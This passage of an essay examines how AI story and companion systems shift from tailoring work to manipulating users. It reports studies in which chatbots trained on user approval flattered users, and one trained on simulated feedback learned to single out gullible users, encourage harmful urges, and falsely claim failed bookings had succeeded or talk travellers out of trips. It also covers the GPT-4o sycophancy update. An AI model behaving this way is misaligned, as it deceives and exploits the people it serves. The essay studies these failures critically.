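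On this account, the system manipulates the nurse even on the night it gives her the better ending. Nobody could tell this from reading the story, because a friend who believed the story needed that ending might have written the same one. This is why the last row of the table differs from the others.

| Account | Horror story | Grief story | Praised poem | Sulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No | No |
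| Any non-rational influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if he doesn't see why the humming is there | Yes, if she doesn't see how praise affects her rating | No |
| Trickery | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if it makes him feel guilt that he has no cause to feel |
| Pressure | No | No | Slightly | Yes |
| Indifference | Depends on how the system chose it | Depends on how the system chose it | Depends on how the system chose it | Depends on how the system chose it |

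A company could object that it isn't indifferent, because it uses ratings in the belief that people rate stories highly for good reasons. The objection is fair if the company checks this belief and changes the objective when the belief turns out to be false. It is less convincing if the company has noticed that compliments raise its ratings and has left them in.

The more serious objection is that Klenk's account covers too much. A pianist in a hotel bar notices which songs bring tips and plays more of them. He wants only to please, and he doesn't ask whether a song gives anybody a reason to be pleased. He appears to meet both conditions, yet hardly anyone would call him a manipulator. The account does exclude some entertainers, such as a comedian who would refuse to pump laughing gas into the theatre because she wants the jokes to give people a reason to laugh.

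Klenk can accept that the pianist manipulates his audience, because he doesn't use the word as a criticism. He thinks parents often manipulate young children permissibly, and that lovers may do the same to each other. But then the compliment could be manipulative without being wrong, and we need a further account of which manipulation is acceptable. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk says his view might classify generative AI too broadly as manipulative, and he lists this among its open problems.

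### Asking to be moved

Fiction and comfort work largely through feeling, so a definition of manipulation that includes every non-rational influence rules out what the requester wanted. A horror story that gave the accountant sound reasons to avoid cellars but didn't frighten her would fail, as would a reply to the widower that set out the evidence on how long loneliness usually lasts.

Readers still complain of manipulation in fiction. *Reflections* (David's Book World, 2016) describes a blogger's irritation with a Khaled Hosseini novel as two characters were about to meet again and the blogger had a distinct sense of "being made to care". Other fiction had deeply affected the same blogger, who denied that it was all a trick.

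Consent seems to explain why the horror story is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on emotions in drama may not be wrong at all, and compares it to misdirection in a game. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* goes further and treats influence as persuasion if the person knows about and meaningfully agrees to it. The accountant met both conditions when she asked for a frightening story.

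But agreeing to an effect doesn't mean agreeing to every way of producing it. If the story had frightened the accountant by using her home address and her daughter's name, she could reasonably object, even though she got the fear she asked for.

It also can't be necessary to get advance permission for every effect, because then no story could surprise anyone. People who ask for fiction accept that it may move them in ways they didn't expect. The widower could have come across a dead wife in a published novel. But he did not clearly accept the use of his own wife's habits to make him cry. Some widowers would be grateful for it and others appalled, and the system could have asked him first.

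The nurse asked for a poem that would affect her, but the note praising the poem affects her opinion of it without being part of it. If she had asked for encouragement, the praise would be part of what she wanted, though she would presumably still want it to be true.

We can't define manipulation by consent alone, because people commonly think that manipulation invalidates consent. Suppose the app has a setting that lets the companion show disappointment, and the widower turns it on after a week of wistful hints from the companion. Whether his consent is valid depends on whether the hints were manipulative, so we would need a way to judge the hints that doesn't rely on consent.

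### Four factors for AI systems

Researchers also need to be able to measure manipulation by AI systems. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* organises possible definitions around four factors, each of which is hard to measure.

The **incentive** factor is looser than the influence incentive described earlier, since it requires only that influencing people would raise the system's reward in training. Researchers can draw a diagram of what the system's decisions affect and check whether any path from a decision to the score passes through someone's state of mind. But it is often unclear what the diagram should contain, since beliefs and preferences are hard to separate, and as of 2023 nobody had applied the method to language models. A model can also learn manipulative behaviour by imitating its training data, which includes novels with manipulative characters.

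A system shows **intent** if it reasons or plans about how its behaviour will affect its objective. One test is whether it had alternatives, and whether the action it took was at least as good as any of them according to its own model of the world. Researchers can't simply read such a world model off a language model, but they could change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. Leaving intent out of the definition is also a problem, because a system that flattered someone once, by chance, might then count as a manipulator.

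**Covertness.** Researchers can ask people whether they noticed an influence, but people may be mistaken, and the question may prompt them to say yes. In the paper, covertness is a likely requirement for manipulation, and influence that people notice but don't agree to counts as coercion. The sulk is hard to class as coercion, though. The widower notices it and hasn't agreed to it, but he can close the app whenever he likes.

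By one definition, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. To apply it, researchers have to decide what would have happened otherwise. Comparing people with how they were beforehand doesn't work, because people change anyway, often for the better. Comparing them with how they would have been without the system is awkward too, since the nurse might have read a paperback instead. Some influence that relies on inertia also seems beneficial, such as making organ donation the default. The paper also warns that an earlier definition for language models, by Kenton and colleagues, might wrongly count a harmless story that plays on emotions as manipulative.

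The grief story shows that incentive, intent, covertness and harm don't always occur together. If tears raise ratings, the system had an incentive to cause them, but we don't know whether it planned to. The influence was partly covert, and whether it did harm depends on whether crying left the widower better or worse off.

### Manipulative methods and harmful results

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question, which measures the method of influence and its result separately. The researchers define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They hold that it always causes *process harm*, because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation. It causes *outcome harm* only if it changes what people believe or do in a way that is bad for them.

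The Google DeepMind researchers ran nine studies on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group read cards that favoured one side. In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it a hidden goal without telling it to use such tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone. Participants then rated their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

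To measure process, a second model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the first model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not.

This large difference in tactics did not produce an equally large difference in results. On policy, both versions of the model beat the cards on most measures, but neither was significantly more effective than the other. The instructions to manipulate did make some difference elsewhere, for instance in strengthening people's existing views about investments. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to change their beliefs where it disparaged some other group. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed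 to guilt when people were already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues call this measure persuasive efficacy because the outcome figures include people whom the model persuaded with good arguments. To avoid causing real harm, they used invented funds and supplements. They did not test companionship, and their list of eight tactics would need changes before anyone used it on stories or poems. A search for appeals to fear would probably flag a horror story, and the list does not include praise for a reader's sensitivity.

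Still, the separation matters because a company that watches only its users' reactions would overlook manipulation that failed. If the widower ignores the sulk and goes to bed at ten, the company's records show an ordinary goodnight. Akbulut and colleagues would still consider an attempt to make him feel guilty for leaving a harm.

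## Changing the work and changing the reader

If a companion app sulks only with people who tend to stay when they feel guilty, it has fitted its reply to the widower as carefully as it fits the lighthouse story to the nurse. A developer who wants to allow one and forbid the other needs a more exact idea of *tailoring*, which so far has meant fitting work to what a particular requester likes, needs or asked for. A system tailors a feature of the work if two conditions hold:

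1. The feature depends on something this requester likes, needs or asked for, so the system would have written it differently for a person who differed in that respect.
2. The feature suits that liking, need or request, as it stood before the requester saw the work, better than what the system would otherwise have written.

When the feature is tailored to something the requester likes, the second condition is R(a, θ₀) > R(b, θ₀), meaning that the requester in her original state θ₀ would rate the tailored work a above the untailored work b. The spaniel by the stove meets both conditions. The sulk meets neither, because it depends on the widower's sense of guilt, which he doesn't like, need or ask for. Complimenting only readers who enjoy praise is an awkward case, because the system has tailored the note that comes with the story, but not the story itself.

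Tailoring overlaps with personalisation, but tailoring may need only the request, while personalisation uses information about an individual, for any purpose. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots, distinguishes personalisation from *customisation*, where the user chooses the settings, and from *adaptation*, where the machine responds to the situation without necessarily keeping a profile of the individual. The nurse's 600-word limit is customisation, and an app that writes shorter stories for everyone after midnight is adapting. The spaniel is personalisation because the system took it from its records. The nurse set the word limit herself, but she may not know what is in those records.

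The definition doesn't make all tailoring legitimate. What a person likes, needs and asks for can conflict, and a system can serve one at the expense of another. The widower, for example, likes cliffhangers but needs sleep.

### A fugue, a novel and a cliffhanger

The simplest distinction is that tailoring changes the work to suit the person, while manipulation changes the person to suit the work. It works well for easy cases. Bringing the missing boat home changes the story, so it is tailoring. Telling the nurse that she has an unusually good ear is manipulation, because it changes her.

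Suppose a fourteen-year-old piano pupil hears a Bach fugue as clatter. Her teacher plays one voice alone and has her sing it, then adds a second voice while she keeps singing. After a winter of this, she can follow three voices at once and asks to hear the piece again. The teacher has deliberately changed the pupil to suit the fugue, without changing the fugue, and parents pay him to do this.

One could keep the boundary by saying that the teacher changed what the pupil can hear, and that her liking changed only because she now hears more. She would then be like Hume's wine tasters, who noticed something that was really in the cask. This explanation works less well for novels. A reader nearly gives up on a long, slow novel at page 80, finishes it, and then finds the thrillers he used to enjoy thin. He may have learned to notice things, but he has also lost a pleasure. He never agreed to the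 exchange, and the novelist may have hoped to change his taste this way.

The boundary also permits some influence that it should rule out. A system that knows the widower likes cliffhangers could end one instalment on a cliffhanger at midnight and another at one o'clock. It would have changed only the work, to suit his existing tastes, but kept him awake until two. Counting only lasting changes in the person doesn't help either, because that would permit the compliment, whose effect wears off within a week, and still rule out the piano teacher.

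When a rating rises because the reader has changed rather than the work, the higher rating alone doesn't show that the change in the reader was good. Whoever changed the reader needs some other reason for doing so.

### Wants that the supplier creates

Economists had a version of this argument in the mid-twentieth century. The usual defence of ever greater production is that people want the goods. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, argued that this defence fails if producers also create the wants. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the man did not create the demons, it makes sense to find him the goods. But if he bred them himself, and feeding them makes them stronger, he might wonder whether he should get rid of some demons instead.

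Galbraith accepted that a society could reasonably try to satisfy wants with frivolous or even immoral origins, as long as the process of satisfying them didn't also create them. He thought it could create them when people copy what their neighbours buy and when firms advertise. He also took advertising's ability to create a want as a sign that the want isn't urgent, because nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. He concluded only that we can't assume people are better off when production is higher.

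Hayek, in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), accepted that production creates wants but denied that anything followed from it. He thought that, apart from food, shelter and sex, we learn to want nearly everything by seeing what other people enjoy. Nobody wanted literature before it existed, schools try to give children a taste for reading, and Hayek said his own taste for Jane Austen was not "original" with him. If wants matter less when suppliers create them, then literature and music matter little, which Hayek found absurd.

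Hayek also denied that any producer *determines* what people want. Each producer tries to, but it competes with its rivals' efforts and the example of other consumers, and the buyer still chooses among all the offers. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want.

Hayek seems right that a want can be important wherever it came from, and this defeats Galbraith's suggestion that created wants are never urgent. But Galbraith's argument still rules out justifying a product merely by saying that it satisfies the want it created. People who defend literature usually say more than that. They say that it lets readers understand or feel things they otherwise wouldn't, and Galbraith's argument doesn't affect that defence. The company can't justify six months of soup by pointing out that in June the nurse looks forward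 to it. The piano teacher also couldn't justify the fugue lessons merely by his pupil's new liking for fugues, but he can add that she now hears three voices where she used to hear noise.

Hayek's reassurance about competition also depends on conditions that may not hold for the nurse. One system writes her stories and nobody else reads them, so no friend can point out that the last twenty were all the same. She still has her paperbacks and could open a rival's app, so the system hardly determines what she wants. But influence can be objectionable even when it falls well short of that, since otherwise almost no advertisement could be objectionable.

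### Four tests for a change in the reader

If changing a reader is sometimes acceptable, a boundary has to say when. Four tests look promising, and each gets an important case wrong.

Under the *request test*, an effect is acceptable if it falls within what the person requested. The accountant's fright passes, since she asked for a horror story, and so does the pupil's trained ear. The compliment to the nurse fails, because she asked for a poem, not an opinion of herself. The test doesn't detect when earlier results have shaped the request. In January the nurse asked for stories about the sea, and the system put soup in them, which she hadn't asked for. By June she asks for "the usual one, with the soup", so every story with soup passes. Applied strictly, the test also rules out the slow novel, whose reader wanted only something for the train.

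Under the *disclosure test*, an influence is acceptable if the system could explain how it works without spoiling the effect. The compliment fails, since "I praise readers at this point because it raises my ratings" would ruin it. The better ending passes, because the boat's return is just as welcome if the nurse knows that the system added it to please her. But the sulk also passes, because the widower can understand perfectly why the reply makes him feel bad and still stay up. And an honest detective story that hides the murderer's name in a list of wedding guests fails, because the trick works only on readers who don't know about it. One could let the system explain afterwards, when readers of a good detective story enjoy turning back to see how they missed the clue, but by then the nurse has already rated her poem.

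A change passes the *earlier-self test* if the person, as she was before the change, would have accepted it had she known about it. The test can separate two cases that the ratings could not. In January, the nurse might well have agreed to become someone who by June would love slow, nearly plotless stories, but she would probably have refused to become someone who looks forward to the same plot every night.

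The piano pupil is a harder case. Suppose she loves football, and someone tells her at fourteen that in six years she will spend her Saturdays at string quartets instead. She is horrified, but at twenty she is glad that nobody let her refuse. More information might not have changed her mind, because she lacked the experience of hearing the voices separately, which she could get only from the training. Someone can also make the opposite mistake, like Derek, who would agree to become a poet and then hate the life. The answer may also depend on who describes the change, since "stories you can rely on" and "the same story 180 times" are both fair descriptions of the soup.

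That leaves the *rejection test*, under which the requester must still be able to notice the influence and reject it. This test handles the grief story sensibly. An app could show the widower that it had used a note about his wife humming while she cooked, and offer to delete the note. He could then decide whether he wanted such stories, which he can't do if the app hides its notes. But the soup example passes this test too. By June the nurse may notice the formula and have a button to end it, but she doesn't press it because she decides using the taste that the formula gave her.

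It is also hard for people to notice how much a chatbot has changed their opinion. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,000 people in Britain spent three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as space exploration or taxes on the rich, with a chatbot randomly set to argue for or against. Participants rated the chatbot as more persuasive, competent and trustworthy when it shared their opinion. Yet their opinions moved further towards its side when it disagreed with them, so their sense of its persuasiveness was a poor guide to how much it had moved them.

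Some of that movement may not be persuasion. People who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, which in this study would look like movement towards an opponent. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without talking to a chatbot. Even so, its results give little support to the idea that people can tell which conversations have changed their minds.

Combining the tests doesn't solve their problems. A developer who required an influence to pass all four would rule out the detective story and probably the fugue lessons, while one who required it to pass only one would allow the soup and the sulk.

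### The rules developers have published

AI companies have had to choose among such tests, at least implicitly, in the documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. It accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may be content never to learn how to write it, but if they have said they want to improve, they might not endorse the same help.

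This is close to the earlier-self test, but it doesn't specify which self does the reflecting. The January nurse would object to the soup, but the June nurse could reflect for a week and still endorse it. Anthropic also says Claude should give weight to people's long-term flourishing, a standard outside their reactions, but warns Claude against imposing its own idea of what is good for them.

The constitution also has a version of the disclosure test, which treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This version depends on whether the system would be willing to disclose the influence, not on whether the influence would still work once disclosed, so a system with no qualms about compliments would pass. Anthropic objects to such compliments separately, listing flattery, along with manipulation and fostering isolation, among the things that people often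 see as corrosive.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, addresses sycophancy in terms of the job the user has given the model. The Decoder reported that in the February 2025 version, OpenAI wanted its models to be a "firm sounding board" for ideas rather than a source of automatic praise. This is closest to the request test, because someone who asks for an opinion on a draft has requested a judgement, which automatic praise doesn't provide. The same version lets a model push back politely when a request conflicts with the user's best interests. That goes beyond all four tests, because it is based on what is good for users rather than what they asked for or would accept.

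OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This commitment concerns the company's purpose more than the model's methods. A company could sincerely hold to it and still train on the nurse's thumbs-up, because enjoyment is the benefit she asked for. The rules help most when the model gives an opinion that could be honest or dishonest, such as its view of a poem the nurse wrote. A bedtime story contains no such opinion unless somebody adds one. Both documents state intentions, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match them.

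### Five days with a personalised chatbot

All of this would matter less if personalised systems didn't change people much. Akbulut and colleagues looked for such changes in their five-day trial, which randomly assigned people to the chatbot with a memory, the one with a questionnaire profile, or the control. Each day, participants talked for 15 to 20 minutes about a set topic, such as what they value in a relationship or how they show appreciation, and answered questions about the experience. When the researchers asked at the end, participants had clearly noticed the personalisation.

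The table compares each personalised chatbot with the control. The numbers are differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

| Measure | Chatbot with memory | Chatbot with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Impossible suggestions accepted from it | No clear difference | No clear difference |
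| Regret about sharing information | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Comfort asking chatbots for advice | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Willingness to take its advice, after day one | Lower (−0.35) | Lower (−0.41), then partly catching up |
| Personal details disclosed in conversation | Rose faster over the five days | No clear difference |
| Comfort asking human experts for advice | No clear difference | Higher (0.29) |
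| Belief that it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | Lower (−0.23) | Lower (−0.16) |

The null results are more striking, because people often assume that a system that has detailed information about its user will draw that user in. Where the personalised chatbots changed attitudes towards AI advice, they made people slightly more wary of it. The first-day result is odd, because the chatbot with memory had nothing stored yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions to personalise may have changed how it talked.

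The finding about human experts is also unexpected. In the control and memory groups, people became less comfortable asking other humans for advice over the five days, but the profile seemed to prevent this with friends and experts. The researchers guess that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. What people disclosed is also relevant to the rejection test. People using the chatbot with memory seem to have revealed more as the days went on, but they did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did. The difference in disclosure is small and comes from an exploratory analysis without correction for multiple comparisons.

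Several larger changes happened in all three groups. After five days, participants found it more acceptable to share intimate information with an AI and to look to one for care or friendship. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of this came from talking to one and how much from answering questions about chatbots every day.

The researchers had planned for about 380 people in each group, enough to be fairly sure of detecting a difference of 0.3, but ended with about 330, so they could have missed smaller effects. They also told the chatbots to use only what people had stated and not to guess at anything more, whereas a commercial system might guess. They measured attitudes rather than tastes. Testing whether a system had changed what the nurse enjoys would require showing her the same few stories in January and June, and comparing her responses with those of readers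 who had spent those months on something else.

### The case for learning one person's preferences

Whatever the risk, developers have good reason to learn what individuals like. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a reward model fitted to everybody's choices serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, training on the combined ratings favours directness, and the 40% consistently get answers they like less. If raters also split 60 to 40 on formality and on length, and all three preferences are independent, a model that always followed the majority would suit only about 22% of people on all three.

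Gârbacea also cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models over others on LaMP, a benchmark of tasks that depend on who is asking. The argument fits Higashi's findings about paintings and is hard to dispute in the case of the nurse's story.

But Gârbacea concedes that the same knowledge of someone's values, biases and emotional weak points would help a manipulator choose appeals that are likely to work. Over a long period, a model could shift a person's preferences in a direction that suits the company while seeming only to serve that person, which Gârbacea calls "preference laundering". The opposite danger is that a system will satisfy people's present tastes so well that they never meet anything that might lead them to revise those tastes.

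Gârbacea argues in one reply that averaged models manipulate people too, by making everyone more alike. This stretches the meaning of "manipulate" a long way, since a company that gives everybody the same bland prose isn't exploiting anyone in particular. The proposal to limit what systems may personalise is more useful. It would allow them to personalise style, tone, length and format, require safeguards for value-laden or emotionally charged subjects, and keep factual accuracy the same for everyone. People should also be able to see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, as the rejection test would require.

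These limits would protect the accountant from an adviser that adjusted the facts about her savings to suit her mood. They would protect the nurse much less, because a bedtime story consists largely of style and tone, which the proposal treats as clearly appropriate to personalise. A system could give her a taste for soup by changing only those.

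## What happens when systems are trained on users' approval

Style and tone also changed most when Meta trained a chatbot on its users' approval. Users of the company's assistant, Meta AI, can add a heart to any of its messages. They do this for only about one message in a thousand, often as a friendly way to end a conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts to train new versions of the assistant and then tested them on the public.

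### Three weights on a heart

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to still be using the assistant in their second week. But people who like the assistant probably both give hearts and keep using it, so this correlation doesn't show that earning hearts brings people back.

They trained a reward model on a million messages, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict which messages would get a heart. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the assistant correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those versions had produced in live use. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

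In training, the assistant wrote four answers to each request and learned from the one that scored highest. The score combined three reward models. Two were trained on expert annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety, and had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The third was based on hearts, and Han and colleagues set its weight to 0, 0.1 or 0.3 to make three versions of the assistant. Each version then answered at least a million messages from the public.

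| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test requests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless test requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain could be close to zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%. The larger gain is clearly above zero, with an interval of 19% to 37%.

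According to the paper's introduction, the gain of up to 28% came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the figures don't support this. Both versions trained on hearts broke safety rules more often, and helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. Han and colleagues report the larger fall in helpfulness as 16%, but this percentage is hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. If the score is on the usual scale, a gap of 0.25 is modest and means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time.

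### Which changes were improvements

Some of the extra hearts probably marked better answers. Hearts rose most in role play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where warmth is often part of what people want. For example, someone who asked a character to be affectionate and got a warmer reply got more of what they asked for.

The goodbyes are much harder to defend. The version with the highest weight overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!" and answered one run of gibberish with a farewell every time. The reward model also favoured a reply that answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice to chat. Goodbyes didn't make conversations more enjoyable, but messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, presumably because people who had enjoyed a conversation gave one as they left.

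The goodbyes explain little of the gain, though. They rose by about two per hundred messages, and even if a goodbye doubled a message's chance of a heart, the increase would account for only about 7% of the extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from the new tone, which Han and colleagues describe as more positive and "bubbly".

Whether the tone was an improvement depends on what the person wanted. When one user said the day was going badly, the original assistant offered to listen and asked what was on the user's mind. The reply that the reward model scored higher also offered to listen, but ended with encouragement and a list of resources instead of a question. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The widower, who wanted to talk, would probably be better served by the question, even if he would send a heart to be polite.

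The live test can't settle the question because it counted only hearts, which flattered readers may give as readily as satisfied ones, and nobody asked users for their verdict a week later. The highest weight produced about 280 extra hearts per million messages, but most users gave no feedback, and the change in tone reached many of them too.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Meta's users mostly rewarded kindness. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what similar training does when some users approve of answers that harm them (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Because testing this on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical, they simulated the users with language models.

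The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round it talked with thousands of simulated users, and a model playing the user rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to write more like the thumbs-up conversations and less like the thumbs-down ones before starting the next round.

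| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Has a harmful urge and approves of encouragement | To encourage drinking, theft or violence |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, and enjoys it if persuaded | To leave out the risks |
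| Politics | Reveals an opinion in the question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist who was spending much of her salary on lottery tickets considered selling medicine from work to pay for more tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and said she was only borrowing against her future winnings. The chatbot had behaved well in most of the settings before training, and the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same behaviour.

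At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for therapy, so they mixed in users who rewarded good advice. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, which described the susceptible users, who rewarded bad answers, as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else sensible advice.

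The chatbot learned to target susceptible users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In a version where half the users were susceptible and the profiles differed only in favourite colour, it learned to mistreat people who liked red, and did so faster than before. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, so that it could identify susceptible users only by talking to them, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of conversations with other users.

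This looks very much like tailoring. The pharmacist wanted to hear that her plan was fine, and the chatbot gave her an answer that pleased her at the expense of what she needed. It would not have given someone else the same answer.

### Letting another model veto the examples

Williams and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several variants, including giving GPT-4o-mini written principles, having it rate harm on a five-point scale, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no variant was clearly best.

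In the booking setting, it also changed the form of the behaviour. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A traveller who was falsely told that a booking had succeeded would find out at the airport, but one who stays at home may never learn that it failed.

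Filtering was less effective than one might expect. In therapy and politics, the judge could recognise much of the harmful behaviour, but the chatbot still learned it from the borderline conversations that got through. Even with the worst examples removed, the chatbot's score rose as it moved towards that behaviour.

The researchers also mixed in safety training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. But those tests were unreliable. When only 2% of therapy users were susceptible, the chatbot's sycophancy and toxicity scores were no different from before training, because the tests didn't include the people it had learned to exploit.

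### What a simulated user can show

The researchers wrote the weakness into the simulated users, so the experiments are not evidence of how many real people have it. They also chose convenient conditions, in which the booking tool always fails and a user who takes the harmful advice always has a good time, at least until the conversation ends. Feedback was plentiful, with a thumbs rating on an eighth of the conversations, whereas Meta received one heart reaction per thousand messages.

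The experiments show that the training method can find such people if they exist and leave some trace in the conversation, even if no developer wants this. Showing this seems the right use for a simulation. The 2% result makes it more worrying, because it is plausible that one user in fifty sometimes approves of bad advice.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that, in another simulation, one small model's honesty fell substantially only when the share of users giving biased feedback reached nearly 40%. This is compatible with the earlier figure, since a model can mistreat a few people without its average honesty changing much. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers trained models to write product descriptions that would make simulated customers buy, and found that the descriptions also worked better on real people. So tricks learned from simulated people can work on real ones,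 at least in advertising. This doesn't show that a real pharmacist would give a thumbs-up to the advice about the medicine.

### An update that people liked

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

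The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that included better use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the new version. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that this was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which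 took about a day.

If the identity claim were true, the testers would have had no grounds for complaint, because users reacted favourably. But users did not all react the same way, since their feedback was among the things OpenAI was watching over the weekend when it changed its mind. OpenAI said in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People can enjoy being told that their idea is brilliant and find the same praise grating a few days later.

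The episode is good evidence that an update can pass a live test of users' approval and still be bad. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal.

Live tests can also mislead because, as *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out, a model can raise its score by changing what people ask for instead of answering better. It might offer an easy follow-up task at the end of each answer, or respond to hard requests in a way that discourages people from trying them again. Its ratings would then rise because users bring it work it does well. For example, the nurse who gets into the habit of asking for "the usual one, with the soup" would improve a company's ratings in this way.

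### When the pressure comes back in use

Even if a developer never trains a model on users' reactions, the incentive remains if the developer later uses predicted reactions to choose among the model's drafts. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, this best-of-n selection needs no extra training and works with almost any model.

Suppose a model that was not trained on ratings includes a compliment in 20% of the stories it drafts for the nurse. If compliments don't affect the reward model's scores, 20% of the stories she receives will have one. But if the drafts with compliments all score somewhere in the top quarter, she will get a compliment 55% of the time when the system picks the best of four drafts and 79% of the time when it picks the best of sixteen, even though the model writing the drafts hasn't changed.

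Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general rule. Let g be 1 if a draft has the unwanted feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the share of the model's possible drafts that score no higher than this one. Choosing the best of N drafts changes the rate of the feature by

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

The covariance is positive if the feature is more common among higher-ranked drafts and negative if it is less common among them. It is zero if every draft has the feature or none does, so selection can make an existing feature more common but can't introduce a new one.

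One experiment used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, it compared reward models' scores for 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing from more drafts made the final answer more sycophantic on those questions and more truthful on the rest. Whether selection increases sycophancy therefore depends on which answers the reward model has learned to score higher.

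The experiment used public reward models and questions with right answers, so it provides little direct evidence about requests for stories or companionship. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be greater when the person who writes a request also rates the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the request and prefer answers that confirm it. Thumbs-up buttons collect ratings this way, but Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the conjecture.

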